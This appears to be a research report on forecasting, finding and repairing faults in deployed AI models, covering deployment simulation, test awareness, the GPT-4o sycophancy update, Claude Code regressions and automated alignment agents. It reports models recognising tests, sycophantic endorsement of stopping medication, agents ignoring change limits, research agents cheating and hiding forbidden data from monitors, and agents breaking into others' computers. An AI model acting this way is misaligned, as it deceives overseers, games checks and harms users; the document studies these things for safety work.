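In the main study, GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. This makes the comparison consistent, but it can also hide errors. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. For every real case it flags, it will flag about ten false ones. The forecast will match the measured production rate because both consist mostly of the same kind of false alarm.

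Some labels also depend on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if this reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A grader could therefore report less dishonesty in a newer model only because its reasoning contains less evidence of it.

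The main study also excludes much of what people do with OpenAI's models: ChatGPT's business accounts, coding sessions in Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. That last group would include the shop's chatbot. An agent that deletes files probably does so in a coding session, so the headline results provide little evidence about faults of that kind.

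New abilities create another gap, because people use a more capable model differently. If the shop's new chatbot can place orders and the old one couldn't, the old conversations contain few requests to place an order and no record of what happens when an order goes wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it could miss misbehaviour that builds up over a long conversation. However, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. Sheahan, who co-wrote the study, accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures will inevitably appear only after release.

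All eleven people who wrote the main study worked at OpenAI, which also chose the categories, built the graders and holds the data. They reported results that count against their method, and they disclosed a copying error. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better than it was compared with assuming no change. But nobody outside the company appears to have replicated the forecasts, and doing so fully would require access to private conversations.

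### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

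The researchers also searched the chains of thought, because a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. It reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% in production. The rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production on every measure.

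Similar overall rates don't prove that a model can't tell simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 could flag 5% of each group for different reasons, and a newer model might detect cues that GPT-5.2 missed. A stricter test would be to show a model one real and one simulated conversation and ask it which is which.

Models may also detect a test internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

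Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another experiment, on reasoning models with public weights, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers. The size and direction of the effect seem to vary by model, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

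Developers also can't always make a test look real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. A model that knows something about how people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The study, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares its invented scenarios with Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff, which at least shows how realistic the scenarios are.

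The problem affected the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw more evaluation awareness in Astra. Transformer reported that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is fairly easy when the model only has to write a reply. But a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other systems, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

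Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and permission to read from network services but not change them. If an agent asks to run the shop's tests, for example, the second model can run them on the copy. If the agent tries to send a refund, the second model makes up a plausible confirmation without moving any money.

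The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge was given the real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. But both were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still detect differences.

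When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on past GPT-5.4 sessions, the simulated misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted slightly more misbehaviour than for GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it minor, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or started editing when the user had only asked a question. These findings are specific enough for engineers to act on, while a single misbehaviour rate usually isn't. Astra's system card reports a similar simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

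*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Latin American bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to test changes to its customer-service agents before customers see them. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Any tool that could change something returns an invented response, so effects on the bank's real systems remain untested. Nubank runs the conversations in batches of 100, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 3% of conversations but too few to find rare faults reliably. The bank uses the simulations to choose and improve versions, not to forecast misbehaviour rates, so this work doesn't replicate OpenAI's results.

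### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

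*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to the one in production, although nobody had designed the prompts to elicit it. But individual forecasts could be far off. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

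The forecasts were worst for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which is unsurprising because the conversations are old and short. About two-thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. The two figures must be different kinds of average, and a few very large errors probably account for the 37-fold difference.

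Public data also lets researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four AI developers and had GPT-5.4 judge them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked these models in almost the same order. This could mean that both methods detect serious misalignment, or that both mostly detect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from OpenAI, its own developer. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

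### Estimating failures that no test has shown

OpenAI estimates that deployment simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Other researchers have tried to estimate the rates of rarer failures without running millions of conversations.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails to extract dangerous instructions once might succeed one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. For a specific answer, the researchers can calculate it from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear.

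In a larger set of prompts, the most dangerous one will usually have a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that this increase tends to follow a pattern. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by about the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10^−4) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, so the forecast continues like this:

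| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |

In practice they fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts of the worst prompt were that close. Even with such a wide margin, a developer may be able to tell whether a problem is likely to appear at all. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to rank highest. They also depend on the test prompts resembling those the model will meet later. The experiments used model-written prompts and Claude models from 2024.

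Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. The researchers sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each by how likely the original model would be to write it:

estimated rate = average of [1 if the reply is harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

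Suppose 10% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate is then 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful replies, while the original model would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of producing one. This technique, called *importance sampling*, estimates the risk for one prompt at a time and needs access to the model's internals. It will underestimate the risk if the original model can fail in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

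Williams and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to whole conversations. If nearly all cases of a one-in-10-million failure occurred in an identifiable 1% of conversations, testers could sample only those. The failure would then appear about once in 100,000 conversations, and testers would need 300,000 conversations instead of 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, a tool that uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating, according to its research blog. This approach depends on testers knowing which conversations to sample, and a new kind of failure may well occur in the 99% they skip.

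## How faults in released AI products were found and repaired

Some faults will first appear when people use the product, no matter how many conversations its developer simulates. The developer then has to limit the harm, often before anyone knows the cause.

### Means of repair

Suppose the online shop's chatbot starts approving every refund that customers ask for. The usual repairs each change a different part of the product:

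| Repair | What it changes | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Which version of the model or program users get | Faults that the earlier version also had |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | The tendency in the weights, which may outweigh an instruction |
| Harness fix | The code that supplies the model's tools, memory and settings | Mistakes the model makes even when all of that works |
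| Filter | Which requests or replies get through | Faults that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Retraining | The weights | Behaviour that nobody has described well enough to train against |

Rollback withdraws the whole new version, including its improvements. A harness fix can be much more precise, but someone has to find the faulty line first. Filters suit faults that are easy to define. A filter could block any refund larger than the price paid, but filtering out flattery would require judging how much praise each customer's idea deserves.

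A system prompt is the easiest thing to change, but new instructions can backfire. *Beacon* (2025) describes an attempt to make models less swayed by their users. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made most of its errors when a question was emotionally framed, so the researchers added an instruction to counter this. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. By the paper's figures, errors due to emotional framing rose from about 7.5% of answers to 14.7%, and a new kind of error appeared.

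Retraining is the only one of these repairs that changes the model's underlying tendency, and it is also the slowest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. ChatGPT praised a deliberately terrible business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. It told another user, who claimed to have stopped their medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them.

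OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks the fault arose. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

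An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

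OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't support it with an experiment that removed one change at a time. The system message may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did an *A/B test*, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

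No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models prohibited it, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems. The company therefore had to weigh good results from other tests against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the test results and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

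The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much people used the product. It was weaker evidence than it seemed because the model had been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model that has learned to be agreeable will do well in such a test.

OpenAI's staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects and began a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

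OpenAI promised to treat unwanted behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some releases early, and announce even small updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification. OpenAI has since published forecasts from deployment simulation, so it evidently now measures more kinds of behaviour before release, though outsiders still can't check how testers' doubts affect release decisions.

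### How common sycophancy is in 2026

Researchers test for sycophancy in several different ways. The simplest is to challenge a correct answer. In the benchmark SycophancyEval, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes it, a user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the model either keeps its answer or gives it up. Other tests include a user's political or philosophical views in the question and record how often the model agrees. SYCON Bench continues the argument over many turns and measures how soon the model changes its position.

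The ELEPHANT benchmark tests *social sycophancy*, or excessive protection of a user's self-image. Some of its questions come from people who describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It counts replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance, or accept the user's version of events without question. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), researchers using such advice questions found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

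The first sort of test can easily mislead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. But a model that changes a wrong answer to a right one has done well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates *regressive* sycophancy, when a model abandons a correct answer, from *progressive* sycophancy, when it abandons a wrong one. The net effect of a challenge is:

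change in correct answers = (wrong answers × share corrected) − (right answers × share abandoned)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If, when challenged, it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses 8 right answers and gains 10, so the challenge helps. A benchmark that counts only abandoned right answers would record this as a failure.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that reply length matters a good deal to how models revise their answers. When a model had too little room to finish reasoning, abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones both seemed to result from a single tendency to change answers. When it had room for a full reply, the two behaved like separate tendencies, and correction became the larger effect. Some published sycophancy rates may therefore partly measure how short the researchers made the replies.

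The best figures on sycophancy in real use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which someone wanted personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when people argued with Claude and 9% when they didn't.

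Anthropic used another of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader and checked only a small subset by hand. These rates also don't show how Claude compares with its competitors. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. The model in their main experiment was typical of the market and gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it.

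Even so, that model moved people away from their first inclination on average. The experiment covered 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money and sharing it with a stranger. A deliberately more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it still didn't measurably push people towards their initial choice compared with no chat. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The result suggests that ordinary sycophancy does less damage to everyday choices than many people fear, because useful information in the same reply can outweigh it, but it offers little reassurance about cases such as someone seeking approval to stop their medication.

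### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seemed to get worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The weights stayed the same, and programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic notified users of the change, but many soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

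Anthropic first responded by making the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended medium effort on Hacker News as "a sweet spot" for most users. The company restored the higher default on 7 April.

A second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see later why it made an edit. Anthropic also keeps recently used conversations in a *cache*, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity the cached copy had expired anyway, so engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. The software instead deleted it on every later turn. This invented sketch has the same fault:

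```python
if session.idle_minutes > 60:
    session.clear_old_reasoning = True

def next_turn(session):
    if session.clear_old_reasoning:
        delete_old_reasoning(session)   # nothing sets the flag back to False
```

Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude kept only its latest block of reasoning. It continued to edit files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Deleting the earlier reasoning also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

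On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To restrain it, staff had added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the limit reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

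### Why the causes were hard to find

The three faults overlapped, and each affected different people:

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March – 7 April | Lower effort and caching bug |
| 7–10 April | Caching bug |
| 10–16 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Length limit |

A programmer who had manually set effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed no problem until 16 April, and might then have blamed the new model. Someone who often left a session idle over lunch would have found Claude still forgetful on 8 April, after Anthropic had restored the effort setting, and could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the problem. Together, such complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual complaints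 about any popular product.

The caching bug passed reviews by people and automated tools, tests of individual functions and the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. To catch the bug, a test would have had to resume such a session and then send at least one more message, because the first deletion was intentional.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, affected how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

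The length limit was different because the evaluations did run but were too narrow. Small drops in performance are also hard to detect. If an agent normally completes 70% of tasks and a change lowers this to 67%, testers need nearly 4,000 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

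Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and the reviewers knew that these pull requests contained something serious. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, so the test doesn't show whether a busy engineer would have acted on the warning. Opus 4.7 was released to the public six days after the fix. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote the faulty code, so the case isn't evidence for or against code written by agents.

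Some complaints remain unexplained. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with nearly 235,000 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that she found Claude had moved from reading files first towards editing them straight away. That fits the three faults Anthropic found, but TechRadar reports that she dated the decline to around February, before any of them. From 9 February, Anthropic had let the model decide how long to reason, which might partly explain the earlier date. InfoQ also mentions a user who still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

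Other evidence that circulated at the time was weak. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so the tests show hardly any change between the two models. OpenAI's models did much better, at around 30%.

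Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and will gradually release changes that might reduce capability, with a waiting period. It will also give its review tool access to more repositories.

### Who noticed, and how long repair took

| Fault | Who noticed first | Time from release to repair | Was it a known kind? |
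|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Some of OpenAI's testers, before release | About 4 days | Yes, and OpenAI's own rules forbade it |
| Lower effort | Users | 34 days | Yes, Anthropic had measured the loss and accepted it |
| Caching bug | Users | 15 days | An ordinary programming mistake, but nobody expected it here |
| Length limit | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | Partly, since staff had tested for lost quality |

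OpenAI fixed a fault in a model's weights in four days by returning users to the old weights, which it could do before it understood the cause. Anthropic took 15 days to fix a bug in ordinary code, although code is much easier to correct than weights. It could have withdrawn the caching change responsible for the bug just as quickly, but it first had to find out which change that was.

Some symptoms were also easier to spot than others. A single absurdly flattering reply is easy to recognise and share, but a forgetful coding agent is harder to identify because any agent sometimes forgets things, so a user would need to compare many sessions. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that by 16 April people on several forums were exchanging benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. Anthropic credits them with making the repairs possible.

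How the companies responded to complaints also affected the delay. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, according to Nolan, and some customers felt it was blaming them. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's full explanation came about seven weeks after the first fault. OpenAI admitted its mistake within days, but had ignored a warning from its own testers.

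Both histories come mainly from the companies themselves. Some users suspect that Anthropic lowered the effort setting and deleted old reasoning to save computing power. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, though it acknowledges that demand has strained its systems. A model that reasons less is both faster and cheaper to run, so the published facts are consistent with wanting either to speed up responses or to cut costs.

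### Whether repairs to trained behaviour last

Rolling back GPT-4o removed the April update but not any sycophancy the earlier version already had. A lasting repair also has to carry over into the training of later models, and this can fail even when the fault is trivial.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. The company measured this but didn't find it alarming. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that its use was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

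OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned these creatures with answers to the same tasks that left them out. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to ordinary replies. The company thinks some of the model's own answers then became training examples for later versions, which would have reinforced the habit.

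In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had an even stronger tendency to mention goblins than GPT-5.4. For its coding product, Codex, the company used an instruction in the prompt instead. About four months passed between the first clear measurement of the quirk and the discovery of its cause. The quirk was mostly harmless, but an unsafe habit could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

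Anthropic made a more deliberate attempt to make a later model less sycophantic when giving relationship advice. The company identified how people argue with Claude in these conversations and had a model write practice scenarios with the same patterns. During training, Claude gave two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the result, staff had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if it had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in the relationship conversations, and it improved in other areas too.

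Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't tell how much the new scenarios contributed. The test may also favour new models slightly, since its conversations were chosen because old models had failed in them.

Later training can weaken a repair even if nobody intends it to. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded as a model received more *fine-tuning*, further training for a particular purpose. Training one Llama model on a dataset with harmful examples raised the success rate from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. Training on mathematics or code also raised the rate, but by much less.

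Two experiments with harmless training data were more reassuring:

- *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) first trained models to ignore misleading cues in a prompt, then gave them a short course of ordinary training. Google's Gemma model lost 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the method. But a copy that had never received the repair also became more suggestible, and after allowing for this the researchers found no clear loss.
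- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness. Most of the gain in safety survived. In the reverse order, the safety training wiped out almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

Ordinary later training doesn't necessarily undo a repair, but an AI developer can't assume the behaviour will stay as it was. Even in the Gemma experiment, the unwanted behaviour partly came back, and it would matter little to users whether the repair had weakened or the model had become more suggestible in general. A developer can mix examples of the desired behaviour into later training, a method called *replay* that *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines. It can also repeat its tests after each round. None of these experiments followed a commercial model through a year of updates.

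### What a repair can damage

Training a model to distrust what users tell it can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, in which a user then suggested the correct answer. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. If a shop repaired its chatbot this way, the chatbot might stop approving false refund claims but also reject claims from customers who had really been charged twice.

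A method that rewarded careful reasoning did better, with acceptance rates of 65% to 80%. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several kinds of repair had the same trade-off, and that giving in to pressure and accepting good evidence relied partly on the same internal components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found signs of the trade-off in leading commercial models, even when researchers only added an instruction to the prompt. The results about reply length suggest that the two tendencies are easier to separate in models that reason at length before they answer. A lower sycophancy score isn't enough to show that a repair worked, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

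### Repairs by automated researchers

Retraining usually takes a researcher many rounds of proposing a method, running it and checking for side effects. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that does some of this work by itself and reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried the idea on a larger scale, on ten failures including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and reward hacking.

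For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the method didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small model, after which a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks:

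share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a benchmark would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The program also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

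According to Anthropic, which supported the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only fitted their methods to the tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

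The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would typically look about 8 points better than it was. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas for two days with the same equipment, but a person costs $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent, so few could afford to run it 150 times.

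The models under repair had only about two to seven billion weights. In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's training against misbehaviour. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had used the same kind of automated audit to choose among its attempts, and the audit covered only these ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many more.

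Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues monitored. Most of these times, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance, and some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of these attempts was counted as a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. A model that left this out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

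Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs would survive extensive later training, so their durability is also unknown. The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the later one, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why that limit matters. When nobody can easily judge whether safety research is right, agents may produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Benchmarks reduce this danger, but someone has to build them first. An automated researcher might have made GPT-4o less sycophantic in a day or two in April 2025, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy score for it to improve.

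## Monitoring plans made before deployment and how they performed

Anthropic spent weeks separating real faults in Claude Code from the usual complaints. A monitoring plan should make this quicker, because staff decide before release which measurements would worry them and how they would respond. European law will soon require such plans for some systems, and AI developers have made promises of their own. In 2026, agents that several AI developers were still testing broke into other organisations' computers. Existing plans mostly covered released products.

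### What a usable plan contains

Suppose the online shop is about to launch a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds, and it expects 5,000 conversations a day. Its plan has to state which *signals* staff will watch, how many conversations they will check, what number counts as an alarm (the *threshold*), who is responsible, and what that person will do. A short version could look like this:

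| Signal | Sample | Threshold | Who acts | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund larger than the price paid | Every refund | 1 | Engineer on call | Switch off the refund tool and let staff handle refunds |
| Contact with a system outside the approved list | All network traffic | 1 | Engineer on call | Disconnect the assistant, keep the logs, warn the other system's owner |
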